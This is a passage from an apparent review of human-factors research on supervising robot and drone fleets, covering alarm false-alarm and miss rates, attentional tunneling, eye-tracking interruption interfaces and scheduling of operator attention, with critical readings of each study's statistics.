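In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms were nearly as slow to look at the gauges during inspections as pilots with no alarm. After looking, they took about seven more seconds to respond, presumably to check that the failure was real. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked within four seconds whenever it sounded. They detected only 58% of failures, but that figure includes failures for which no alarm sounded, so it does not mean they ignored the alarm. In routine flight they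 spent 19% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 6% for pilots with a perfect alarm, and they tended to find fewer targets on the ground.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the theory with many more alarm errors. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge, which failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while another group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

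When the alarm was real, students took 1.7 seconds to respond if they were used to false alarms and 0.4 seconds if they were used to misses. The students used to misses also caught 95% of the failures for which no alarm sounded. Watching for those failures made their tracking worse, but the students used to false alarms tracked at least as badly, even while their alarm was silent. They had no reason to watch the gauge then, because their alarm never missed a failure. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may make people distrust the alarm altogether. They also mention that Levinthal and Wickens found similar effects with two and four drones.

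These students divided their attention between two equally important tasks, so the experiment shows how errors change trust, not how an alarm affects someone who is tunneling. But the eye-tracking results suggest that distrust matters more when people are absorbed in a task. Pilots with frequent false alarms still detected every failure in routine flight, responding in 3 seconds, but detected fewer than half during inspections.

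False alarms are hard to avoid in a fleet because serious faults are rare. Suppose software checks each of eight vehicles once a minute, and one check in 500 coincides with a real fault. If the software catches 95% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, the operator will get almost five false alarms an hour and about one real one.

Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that alarms stop being useful when their reliability falls below about 70%. Whether the software in this example meets that threshold depends on what reliability means. It gets far more than 70% of its checks right, but only about 16% of its alarms are genuine, which is the rate an operator experiences.

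If the operator needs two seconds to see whether an alarm is genuine, six alarms an hour take up only 12 seconds. The greater danger is that the operator stops checking them, or puts off checking until the end of a rescue. A designer could reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more faults. It may be better to make each alarm quick to check, for example by showing the vehicle's name and the abnormal reading beside the view the operator is already using.

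## Can the interface detect the fixation and interrupt it?

An interface can interrupt absorbed operators by hiding the display they are staring at. When researchers tried this with people driving a real robot, nearly everyone made the right decision, but the researchers had also made other changes that may have contributed to the result. Eye tracking can help software judge whether an operator has overlooked a problem, but warnings timed by eye tracking have not clearly outperformed a plain warning that appears as soon as the problem arises.

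### The robot that turned for home

An extra warning does not help an operator who cannot shift attention from the current display. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, therefore tried information removal, briefly hiding that display and showing a message in its place.

The 23 participants, all French defense staff, sat in a closed room and supervised a ground robot outdoors through panoramic video. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a metal target with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick and had to bring the camera within 1.5 meters of the target to read the messages.

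During this task, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event and the robot started driving itself back to base. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice to show that the robot had taken control, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". No alarm sounded. Participants could still override the robot by moving the joystick, but they had been told to let it return immediately if the battery ran low, and they had practiced this once.

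Twelve people received only these signals. Eight kept trying to read the target, and all eight said afterward that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen, although the robot's behavior had surprised them. For the other 11, the video vanished for one second when the battery event began. An explanation of the robot's behavior then took its place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for another three. All 11 noticed the problem, and 10 let the robot go home. The eleventh kept trying to read the target for 50 seconds, believing that the battery would last.

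| After the battery event | Ordinary signals only | Video hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in how often gaze moved between areas | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.5 | 1.6 |

Nine of the 11 looked away from the video area during the blank second, before the explanation appeared. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission panel and one at the map. This is the best evidence that the disappearance itself made people look away. But "Supervised" began flashing at about the same moment, and the researchers give no matching figure for the people whose video stayed on.

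### What made people let go?

The difference in decisions, 10 of 11 against 4 of 12, is unlikely to be due to chance. If the treatment had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01).

It is much less clear which part of the treatment worked. The robot stopped during the interruption, which ended the struggle over the joystick and gave participants time to think. The message also told them what the robot was doing, where they were already looking. Printing the same message across the video might have worked just as well without hiding anything. A sound might have too, since a reliable alarm got the Illinois drone pilots to look at a failing gauge within about 4.5 seconds. Dehais and colleagues used only visual signals because they wanted to study visual attention. Their study therefore showed only that the whole package worked better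 than a weak alternative, an orange icon and a few changed words.

The gaze and heart-rate results are weaker support than they seem. An operator who has let the robot drive home no longer needs the video to steer, while one who is trying to take back control has to keep watching and may well get agitated. The decision to let the robot drive could therefore have caused the wider gaze and calmer heart rate, rather than the reverse.

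Nearly everyone who noticed the problem followed the instructions, including all four who noticed it in the group with ordinary signals. If the other eight in that group remembered correctly, they carried on because they had not noticed the problem. Removing information is less useful when an operator understands the danger and continues anyway. Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight-simulator experiment in which 2 of 13 pilots who received a similar interruption knowingly continued a dangerous landing.

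A better test would stop the robot and show the same explanation in every group, varying only whether the video disappears. It would need far more people. If 75% made the right decision with the message printed over the video and 91% with the video hidden, researchers would need about 85 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It would also need a second robot. In this experiment, the problem was with the robot already on the screen, and the right response was to stop working. A fleet operator would have to turn to another robot, work out its situation and later resume the first task.

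### Working out when to interrupt

In the French experiment, everyone in the second group got the interruption as soon as the battery event began, so nobody had to detect fixation. A third of the other group noticed the event unaided, so three or four of the 11 people who were interrupted probably did not need it. In a real fleet, software would have to establish that a unit needs help, that the operator has not noticed, and that the operator is unlikely to notice in time. The units' status reports can often show the first, and eye tracking may help with the other two.

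Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026), in *HRI-SA*, tested this kind of detection in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Thirty people supervised one robot in a tunnel and two in a cave, and steered the robots through narrow passages when they got stuck. The robots also sent pictures of possible signs of casualties, such as a helmet or a backpack. Participants had to check each picture as soon as possible, and within a minute. The researchers trained models to detect, every five seconds, whether a picture had been waiting for at least 30 seconds.

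An eye tracker records gaze direction 120 times a second. Software separates fixations, when the eyes rest on something, from the rapid jumps between them, using a threshold of 30 degrees per second. It assigns each fixation and jump to the picture-checking window, one of the robots or somewhere off the screen. It then calculates figures such as the share of the last 40 seconds spent on the checking window and the average length of fixations elsewhere. A model combines these figures with pupil size to give a yes-or-no answer. To see how well this worked for new people, the researchers tested each model on people whose data they had left out of its training.

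| Information used by the best model | Share of late moments detected | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes only | 89% | 57% |
| Pictures waiting only | 74% | 67% |
| Both | 92% | 73% |

The figures for the eyes-only model may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same figures, to two decimal places, for a different model that used both kinds of information. The next-best eyes-only model detected 70% of late moments, and 59% of its warnings were correct.

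A simple timer would work better than all of these models. The interface already records when each picture arrives and when the operator starts checking it, so software can determine without eye tracking whether a picture has waited 30 seconds. Gaze would be more useful for judging whether the operator has seen the request and is about to deal with it. Senaratne and colleagues report participants' complaints that robot interfaces often issue alerts when the operator is already focused on the relevant task. An eye tracker could help suppress those alerts.

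Even the best model would give many false warnings in a fleet where pictures were rarely late. Pictures were late at 16% of the moments tested, and judging from the figures, the model wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If pictures were late at only 1% of moments, a model with the same error rates would be right in about one warning out of eight.

These models detect late responses, which can happen without fixation. Grivel and colleagues tried to detect tunneling itself while people did several cockpit-like tasks at once, with a score display that encouraged them to concentrate on one. They counted 15 episodes in which someone missed an alarm and did nothing on the other tasks for more than 20 seconds. In most cases, side-to-side eye movements were less regular during tunneling than at other times, but in two to four cases, depending on the method, they were more regular. The researchers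 tested whether the averages differed, but did not measure how often a detector would be right about a new person.

Heart rate is even less promising as a trigger. Dehais and colleagues consider it useful for analysis after the event but poorly suited to real-time prediction, because emotion affects it, it varies a lot between people, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. Senaratne and colleagues also recorded pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature, but have so far analyzed only the eye data.

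### Predicting which drone will be hit

A more ambitious approach is to predict a failure early enough to prevent it. In 2010, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton built a model that used eye movements to predict whether someone supervising five simulated drones would act in time to keep a drone out of a hazard. According to Senaratne and colleagues, the model had a detection rate of 84%, and half of its warnings were correct. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because data from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The model also needed a map with the hazards already marked.

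Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, used a later model to warn operators in real time. The warnings halved the rate of damage to drones compared with no warnings, but an ordinary alarm might have done the same.

*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, provides the missing comparison. Their model estimated the risk of damage every half second from three factors: the time between a drone's path first crossing a hazard and the drone reaching it, how long the operator took to look at the objects involved, and how often the operator looked at unrelated objects. When the risk was high enough, the hazard flashed blue.

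In the first experiment, with 22 students, drones took damage an average of 1.9 times when the right hazard flashed and 4.0 times when a random one did. This shows only that a correct warning is better than a misleading one. In the second, with 45 students, the researchers compared the model with a plain warning that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard. Drones took damage an average of 3.8 times with the model and 2.7 times with the plain warning. The difference was not significant, so the plain warning may not be better, but the eye tracker brought no visible benefit. Average damage with the same model doubled between the two experiments, which suggests that averages from groups this small are unstable.

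The two warnings led to different mistakes. The plain one came an average of 41 seconds before the drone would reach the hazard, and the model's came 27 seconds before. With the earlier warning, participants more often looked at the threatened drone and then turned to something else (12 times on average, compared with 5), and more of their errors came from failing to return in time. With the later warning, they acted sooner after looking, but they seemed somewhat more likely never to look. A designer could combine the two by marking the hazard early, then making the mark flash if time is running short and the operator has not dealt with it.

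Some of the errors had nothing to do with attention, because the interface did not let participants steer any other drone while they searched a photograph on behalf of one drone. Participants who saw the warning during a search still had to finish searching before they could steer another drone.

### Reminders of neglected robots

Eye tracking can also help without any prediction. Taylor, Bilgrien and colleagues (2015), in *EyeFrame*, had 42 people guide between 4 and 10 simulated firefighting robots, each on its own map of a building floor. One group saw a red frame around the map they had gone longest without looking at, and a paler frame around the map they had gone second longest without looking at. A frame moved to another map once the person had looked at the framed one for a third of a second. A second group saw frames around random maps, and a third saw none.

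People with the helpful frames scored higher than both other groups and had smaller pupils, which suggests less mental effort. A companion paper, *Human Strategies for Multitasking, Search, and Control Improved via Real-Time Memory Aid* (2015), reports that this group also sent robots straight to the main rescue targets more often. Their advantage over people without frames was about 0.4 standard deviations with four robots and 0.8 with ten. Everyone started with four robots and worked up to ten, so some of this increase may come from practice with the frames.

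The frames also reduced micromanagement. Participants more often sent robots directly to a target instead of guiding them in small steps, and so relied more on the robots' imperfect automation. This may matter as much as the reminder in a fleet, because an operator who steers every turn has little time for the other robots.

The game suited this kind of reminder unusually well because every robot did the same job, and the longer a player left a map alone, the more likely it was to contain someone new to rescue. In a mixed fleet, a parked robot might be safe to ignore for an hour while another needs checking every few seconds. The frame would direct the operator to the wrong robot unless the software also accounted for each robot's condition.

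*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) tested an adaptive ground station that combines gaze with the state of the vehicles and the mission. Thirty people each supervised six simulated drones with a conventional station and with the adaptive one. Whenever a drone entered a mission zone, they had to find a target in a photograph and click the right button before the drone left. The adaptive station recommended which drone to handle first, based on the operator's gaze, the time each drone had left and the operator's usual speed. It also displayed the remaining seconds and turned two parts of the screen red when time was short.

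| Outcome | Conventional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Estimated number of drones one person could handle | 3.0 | 3.3 |

All four improvements were statistically significant but small. Participants completed about three more of the 170 tasks. Their pupils were about 3% smaller, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lighter workload, although different screen colors could have the same effect. Blinking and the share of time spent in fixations did not change significantly.

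Gaze may have contributed little to these gains. Only the recommendation used it, and participants rated the recommendation 0.4 on a scale where 1 meant a little helpful, compared with 1.3 for the color change on the drones' control panels. Lim and colleagues did not test the features separately. They also describe a procedure in which the conventional station came first, but report in the results section that the order was random. If it did come first for everyone, practice could explain much of the improvement. They did not measure how long anyone stayed fixed on one drone, and the station never hid anything.

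### Hiding the screen in an emergency

An operator steering a robot away from an injured person should be staring at the video. This produces much the same eye-tracking data as harmful fixation, so a system that relied on gaze alone might hide the video when the operator needs it most. The models described here do not solve this problem. In the search-and-rescue study, time spent guiding a robot through a narrow passage counted as off-task, and the drone model did not include the importance of the operator's current work.

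The harm also depends on what the vehicle does in the meantime. In the French experiment, participants lost the video for four seconds, but the robot was standing still. The drones in Lim and colleagues' simulation flew at 40 meters per second and would cover 160 meters in that time. Stopping the vehicle is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing.

An unjustified interruption does harm even when nothing crashes, because the operator loses time and may forget what they were doing. If 73% of interruptions are justified, as with the best search-and-rescue model, each justified one has to prevent at least 1.4 times as much harm as an interruption causes for the interruptions to do no net harm. If only one in eight is justified, it has to prevent at least eight times as much. A rate of one in eight may be acceptable when the operator is reading a sign, but not when they are avoiding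 a collision.

Dehais and colleagues regard removing information as a last resort, for serious dangers that ordinary alerts have failed to convey. They also call for a reliable analysis of the situation first. They consider head-up displays suitable for this method because the pilot can find the same information elsewhere. A remote operator who loses the only view of the road or the ground cannot.

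Fleet software could first mark the neglected unit, then add a sound and a short message beside the video. It should hide the video only if the operator still has not responded, the neglected unit's problem is clearly more serious, and the vehicle on the screen is safe without supervision. The operator should be able to restore the video with one key.

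## Does it help when software chooses the next unit?

An alarm signals that a robot needs help, while scheduling software also selects which robot the operator should help next. In experiments, operators who followed the software's order have not performed better overall than operators who chose for themselves, although in theory a good order shortens the average wait without extra resources.

### The operator as a server

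Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator as a server and each robot's request for help as a job. Suppose three robots stop at the same moment and their repairs will take 20, 60 and 180 seconds. The operator will be busy for 260 seconds in any case, but the order determines how long the robots wait:

| Order of repairs | Wait before each repair | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
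| Shortest first (20, 60, 180) | 0, 20 and 80 s | 33 s |
| Random order | Varies | 87 s |
| Longest first (180, 60, 20) | 0, 180 and 240 s | 140 s |

Whenever a longer repair comes just before a shorter one, swapping them reduces the total wait. If the 20-second repair is moved ahead of the 180-second one, one robot waits 180 seconds less and the other only 20 seconds more. Repeating such swaps always puts the repairs in order from shortest to longest, so no other order gives a lower average wait.

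Shortest-job-first ignores urgency, however. If the 180-second repair is for a vehicle stuck on a railway crossing, the rule leaves it there for 80 seconds. If a new 20-second problem also comes up every 30 seconds, the vehicle waits about three minutes. If one comes up every 20 seconds, the operator never gets to the vehicle.

Smith's rule, from 1956, corrects for this by dividing the harm each second of delay does by the time the job takes, and putting the job with the highest result first. The vehicle on the crossing takes 180 seconds, nine times as long as the 20-second repair, so it should go first if each second of its delay does more than nine times as much harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the rule to software agents that send questions to one person. Its model assumes every answer takes equally long, so the most important question should come first if only the person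 can answer. The priorities change when an agent might find the answer itself while it waits.

Yao and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention*, model robots whose performance declines while they work alone and improves while the operator helps them. Their software looks for the order of helping robots that keeps the whole fleet's performance highest, which shortest-job-first cannot guarantee. To limit switching, they require the operator to finish with one robot before starting on another. This would build cognitive lockup into the schedule, since even an urgent failure would have to wait. They tested the method only in simulations without people.

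A schedule like this can deliver its full benefit only if people can switch to whichever robot the software picks without becoming less efficient. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) call this the attention scheduling hypothesis and describe two experiments that tested it.

### Six robots, with and without alarms

In the first experiment, 30 people with no experience of controlling robots supervised six simulated robots searching an office building for victims. The robots followed set routes and sent back video. The operator's main job was to spot victims in a row of small camera pictures and mark them on a map. To mark a victim, the operator had to select the robot, find it on the map and work out which way its camera pointed. Sometimes a robot failed, and the operator had to steer it to the next point on its route.

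Each operator did three 15-minute sessions. One had no alarms. In another, an open queue showed the status of every robot, and the operator could choose which failure to deal with. In the third, a first-in-first-out queue showed only the oldest failure until the operator had fixed that robot or written it off. All the repairs were equally difficult, so the order should not have mattered, and the two queues should have worked equally well if people could follow the software's choices without any loss.

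The three displays did not differ significantly in the area searched, the number of victims found or the workload people reported. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, emphasized that people with the open queue were faster to detect both failures and victims. The later paper gives the figures:

| Measure | No alarms | First-in-first-out | Open queue |
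|---|---|---|---|
| Total time to detect failures | 1,210 s | 1,120 s | 933 s |
| Total time to select robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,548 s | 1,303 s |
| Total neglect time | 1,629 s | 1,887 s | 1,741 s |
| Average time from selecting a robot to marking the victim | 14.9 s | 16.0 s | 17.6 s |

People detected failures 23% sooner with the open queue than with no alarms, a significant difference. The evidence that the open queue was better than the first-in-first-out queue is weaker. Of these measures, only the time people took to select a robot with a victim in view differed significantly between the two queues (p = 0.041). Since the researchers compared several measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

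### Eight robots and the shortest job

In the second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of failure. A robot could get stuck, respond to steering two or three seconds late, lose its camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. In a pretest with ten people, the map failure took the longest to repair, and stuck robots and camera failures took the least time. The researchers used this ranking for a shortest-job-first queue, which showed one failure at a time, and compared it with the other two queues. Unlike in the first experiment, all participants had alarms.

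| Measure | First-in-first-out | Shortest-job-first | Open queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 15.7 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Distance the robots traveled | 293 m | 310 m | 321 m |
| Victims in view but never marked | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| False marks | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Total time from selecting robots to marking victims | 583 s | 478 s | 389 s |

Again, the number of victims found was about the same with every display, and distance did not differ significantly. People repaired significantly more failures with the open queue than with the first-in-first-out queue. Shortest-job-first also seemed better than first-in-first-out, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The number of missed victims differed significantly between all three queues.

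The researchers drew opposite conclusions from these data. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) noted that shortest-job-first was statistically indistinguishable from the best queue on every measure except missed victims, and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the two experiments failed to confirm the hypothesis, because shortest-job-first should have outperformed free choice but did only about as well. The later reading is a fairer test of the theory, but a designer who wants to give operators fewer decisions might accept a queue that performs no worse than free choice.

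Assigning the shortest job first should work better than free choice only if people do not already choose the quickest repairs. Lewis and colleagues do not determine whether the people with the open queue had a good strategy of their own or the people with a single alarm had trouble following it.

Lewis and colleagues' summary table for both experiments contains an error. It lists people with the open queue as faster than people without alarms at marking a victim after selecting the robot, but the detailed results of the first experiment show that they were slower (17.6 seconds against 14.9). The table also lists them as faster than people with shortest-job-first in the second experiment, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.061). The researchers treat quick marking as a sign of good situation awareness. On that measure, the open queue looked worse than no alarms in the first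 experiment and better than first-in-first-out in the second, so its effect on awareness is unclear.

### Did the alarms just move the neglect?

The alarms covered robot failures but not victims, so they may have led people to attend to the robots and neglect the victims. In the second experiment, the people who repaired the most failures also missed the most victims, which fits this explanation. But everyone in that experiment had alarms of some kind, so it cannot show whether people would have missed fewer victims without alarms.

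The count of missed victims can also be misleading. If people found the same number with each queue but missed four more with the open queue than with first-in-first-out, about four more must have come into view, plausibly because robots that spend less time broken down pass more victims. People with the open queue did not find fewer victims, but they did not benefit from the extra sightings.

In the first experiment, people with the open queue were quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, selecting that robot for any reason counted as responding to the victim, even if the person selected it because it had broken down. Faster repairs alone could therefore have produced this result.

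In a real search, overlooking a victim in view may be worse than never reaching that part of the building, because rescuers may believe a robot has searched there and not look again.

### When the software misses failures

*Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that better alarms can shift neglect from one task to another. In the study, 48 students supervised six robots with either an open queue or a shortest-job-first queue. The software reported 90% of failures to half the students and only 50% to the others, who had to discover the rest from the video and the map. Every student knew the software was not perfect.

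With the more reliable software, students repaired more failures and more victims came into view, but students marked a smaller share of those victims. All three differences were significant. Chien and colleagues suggest that the stream of requests drew students' attention away from the cameras. Students with the less reliable software did select robots through the camera pictures more often, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

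More victims came into view with good alarms, so the share marked could fall without students paying less attention to victims. Suppose a student marks 20 of 40 victims with poor alarms and 22 of 50 with good ones. The share falls from 50% to 44%, but the student saves two more people. The number saved matters more to a rescue service than the share, so a lower share alone is not a reason to make alarms less reliable.

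The effect on the share appeared mainly with the open queue. With shortest-job-first, reliability made no significant difference to victims or repairs, and Chien and colleagues conclude that this queue gives stable performance even when the software misses half the failures. But each combination of queue and reliability had only about 12 students, and the researchers do not report testing whether reliability's effect differed between the queues.

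The students may also have largely ignored the shortest-job-first queue. Chien and colleagues used a statistical model to sort each student's clicks into a few recurring patterns, such as steering a robot by hand or choosing one from its camera picture. With the open queue, one pattern consisted mostly of choosing robots from the queue. With shortest-job-first, no such pattern appeared, and students chose robots mostly from the camera pictures. Software that people rarely use can miss half the failures without much affecting their performance.

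A first report on this work, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), concluded that the two queues performed equally well. In the fuller analysis, significantly more victims came into view with the open queue, and students reported the highest workload with the open queue and reliable alarms.

### A computed schedule for eight robots

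Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, tried a schedule that depended on the stage of the mission as well as the robots' condition. Operators had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a simulated maze. They had to send robots to the objects, find a city on a map each time a robot was ready to pick up an object (a stand-in for searching video), and get the robots out before time expired. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside.

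In the first study, 16 people each worked with two, four, six and eight robots. The average score was highest with four to six robots. With eight, people collected no more objects than with six and lost more robots. They could have avoided this by leaving a few robots idle, but only three people did. On average, people with eight robots sent more than six into the maze in the first minute, and in the last minute they had to rush robots out empty-handed.

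The researchers used data from this study to simulate missions. Their model described what happens to a robot while the operator works with it and while it is alone, how long the operator takes to switch, and which robot the operator picks. They then replaced the operator's picks with a schedule and left the rest of the model unchanged. The schedule ranked four robot conditions, such as "needs a destination", for each of the eight minutes. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there are about 110 billion possible schedules (24^8). The researchers searched them with an algorithm that repeatedly combined and altered the best ones.

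The chosen schedule mostly stopped sending robots into the maze during the last three minutes. The model predicted that an operator with eight robots would get more than one extra object and lose less than half as many robots, raising the score by nearly three points.

In the second study, 12 people supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose robots freely, chose with the software's suggestions highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button and worked with the robot the software assigned. The average score was lowest with assigned robots, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.61).

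The statistical test was weaker than it could have been. Each person worked in all three ways, so the researchers could have compared each person's results across them. The reported figures suggest they instead treated the 36 missions as the work of 36 different people. Differences in skill between people then add noise, which makes real differences between the three ways of working harder to detect.

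The model's predictions were also wrong until Crandall and colleagues entered a new search time. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and people found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20. For someone who collected 12 objects, that would free one minute of an eight-minute mission.

Even then, the model predicted too many objects and less than half the actual number of lost robots. The researchers had assumed that people would work with an assigned robot as quickly as with one they had chosen. But people took about 1.6 seconds longer per visit, apparently because they first had to work out what was happening, and over 40 visits that would add up to more than a minute. The predictions fitted once the researchers also corrected for this delay, but only because they had measured it in the same missions the model was supposed to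 predict.

People did not trust the suggestions much. When they chose freely, their choices matched the schedule about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. Seeing the suggestions raised this only to about 60%. The schedule was also odd in places. In the first minute, it prioritized rerouting robots over sending them out, and Crandall and colleagues could not see why that would help.

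Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighted suggestions best, and eight liked assigned robots least, although they reported a lower workload with assigned robots. Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators rather than dictate to them. The preferences support this, but the scores do not show that guidance was any better than letting people choose unaided. Most promisingly, several people said the suggestions had alerted them to robots they might otherwise have missed.

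### Fixating on the schedule

Operators can also fixate on the scheduling aid itself, as one group seemed to do in the earlier experiment with four simulated drones. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) describes that group, whose timeline came with warnings and advice, more fully. The other three groups had a table of upcoming tasks, a plain color-coded timeline, or a timeline with software that armed and fired automatically.

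When the software warned of a busy period, it suggested asking headquarters to postpone an attack to relieve it. Headquarters almost always agreed to requests made 15 minutes ahead but never to those made at the last moment. Postponing one attack could create a new clash later. The software's predictions were much less certain for 10 to 15 minutes ahead than for the next five, but the screen didn't show this.

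In the busier of two sessions in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, 2007), the people with warnings scored significantly lower than the other groups. They also seemed to ask for more postponements (p = 0.065), and some kept asking for the same one until they got it while other drones needed attention. Comparing this group with only the plain-timeline group also showed a significant difference (p = 0.027), but that comparison involved just six people. The researchers inferred the fixation from people's actions and did not use eye tracking.

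Two people became overloaded in the busy session. One worked with only two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to supervise all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing it, and missed six targets. Two people are too few to prove much, but this fits the idea that an overloaded operator can do better by deliberately ignoring some units, which none of the four aids suggested.

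In a second experiment with 15 people, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee replaced the bright highlighting with a plain dashed outline and tested a small star-shaped chart beside each drone's timeline. Triangles grew from the chart if the drone would be late or its tasks would clash with another drone's. Operators could preview the effects of a postponement before requesting it. One group saw the effects on only the drone in question, another saw the effects on all four drones, and a third had no charts.

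People who saw the effects on one drone scored significantly higher than both other groups. Those who saw the effects on all four did no better than people with no chart, and they switched the preview on and off about twice as often (18 times compared with 9), apparently because they found it hard to interpret. The best performers requested few postponements and concentrated on drones that were going to be late. That was sensible because a late drone was certain to miss its target, whereas a clash only meant the operator would be busy.

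### Newer schedulers

Several projects from 2026 focus on which machines should ask for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) presents software that learns when a robot exploring on its own should request assistance, based on the robot's progress and the results of earlier interventions. *FleetAgent* (2026) identifies the vehicles in an autonomous fleet that are likely to need a remote operator and explains what each one plans to do. Such explanations might reduce the time an operator needs to understand an unfamiliar vehicle's situation, the step at which Crandall's operators lost 1.6 seconds.

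In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots, a person chooses the next robot. Two people typically supervise twelve robots. One only steers robots remotely, while the other walks among them, resets them and decides which ones the first person should take over. This split is meant to spare both people the burden of switching between kinds of work. Someone on the floor can also see trouble that a robot's own software might not report.

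People have begun to supervise fleets of software agents in similar ways. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and correcting many long-running AI agents, and a small user study suggests that it makes the agents' work easier to follow. The paper leaves live steering of several agents by a person to future work.

A scheduler may also have to adapt to the individual operator. Zhou and colleagues hope designers will eventually adapt robots' behavior to different operators' patterns of attention. Gaze varied so much among their participants that a schedule with the same switching penalty for everyone would probably suit some people badly.

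### Why were the gains so small?

Having no choice may make people less effective. Crandall's operators disliked having robots assigned to them, and many were frustrated that they could not pick others. But in the eight-robot rescue experiment, people were most frustrated with the open queue, which gave them the most choice. Even with the single-alarm queues in the rescue experiments, people could still select any robot from its camera picture. Loss of choice therefore explains Crandall's results better than those of the rescue experiments.

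The 1.6-second delay is more direct evidence for switching costs. Whether a delay that small matters depends on how much repair times vary. Suppose three repairs take 15, 20 and 25 seconds. Doing them in random order fixes a robot in 40 seconds on average, including the wait, and doing the shortest first reduces this to 36.7. If the operator needs an extra 1.6 seconds with each assigned robot, the average rises to 39.9, which removes almost all of the benefit. With repairs of 20, 60 and 180 seconds, doing the shortest first saves 53 seconds on average, so the same delay hardly matters.

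Software may make switching harder by sending people to robots far from the last one, where they have to learn the surroundings again. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between successive robots in the two rescue experiments. In the first, the average was 22.7 with first-in-first-out and 23.1 with the open queue. In the second, it ranged from 42.6 to 45.4, with no significant differences. People who chose for themselves did not choose noticeably closer robots, so distance does not explain why they did as well or better. Lewis and colleagues suggest in the abstract that closeness may play a role, but reject the idea in their conclusion.

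A schedule can also optimize for the wrong goal. Shortest-job-first minimizes the average wait for repairs, but in the rescue experiments the main task was finding victims, and repairs were secondary. The queue didn't account for whether a robot had a victim in view or was about to enter an unsearched room. An operator who could see the cameras might have had good reason to start with a robot that would take longer to repair. Even a model fitted to the right task can quickly go out of date, as the mouse wheel shows.

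Small samples could hide a real benefit, especially in Crandall's study. With 12 people, the average difference between a person's scores would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations of those differences for even the right statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 people, as in the rescue experiments, that threshold is about 0.5. But small samples do not explain why people who chose freely had slightly better averages than those with assigned robots or shortest-job-first. To show a benefit, a larger study would have to reverse that pattern.

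An experiment could separate the effect of a bad schedule from the effect of having no choice. One group would choose robots freely, and the software would then assign the same robots in the same order to a second group facing the same failures. If the second group did worse, the order could not be the cause. A third group could follow a computed schedule, which would show whether a better order makes up for the loss of choice.

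The researchers should also record the longest time any robot waits, because attentional tunneling is hard to detect from average scores. A schedule that saves no time on ordinary repairs could still be useful if it gets the operator to leave a robot after one minute instead of five.

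## Do the findings hold outside the simulator?

The findings probably apply better to drone pilots than to the people who assist robotaxis. A pilot flying several drones stays responsible for all of them while dealing with one, as participants did in most of the experiments. Waymo, which runs more than 3,000 robotaxis, gives its remote staff one request at a time and does not assign them particular vehicles. Its best-documented failure was a backlog that formed when requests from vehicles arrived faster than staff could answer them.

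### Forty-three robotaxis per person

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles about the people who assist those vehicles remotely. All seven replied by letter, including the truck developer Aurora (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that none would disclose how often its vehicles need help. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance.

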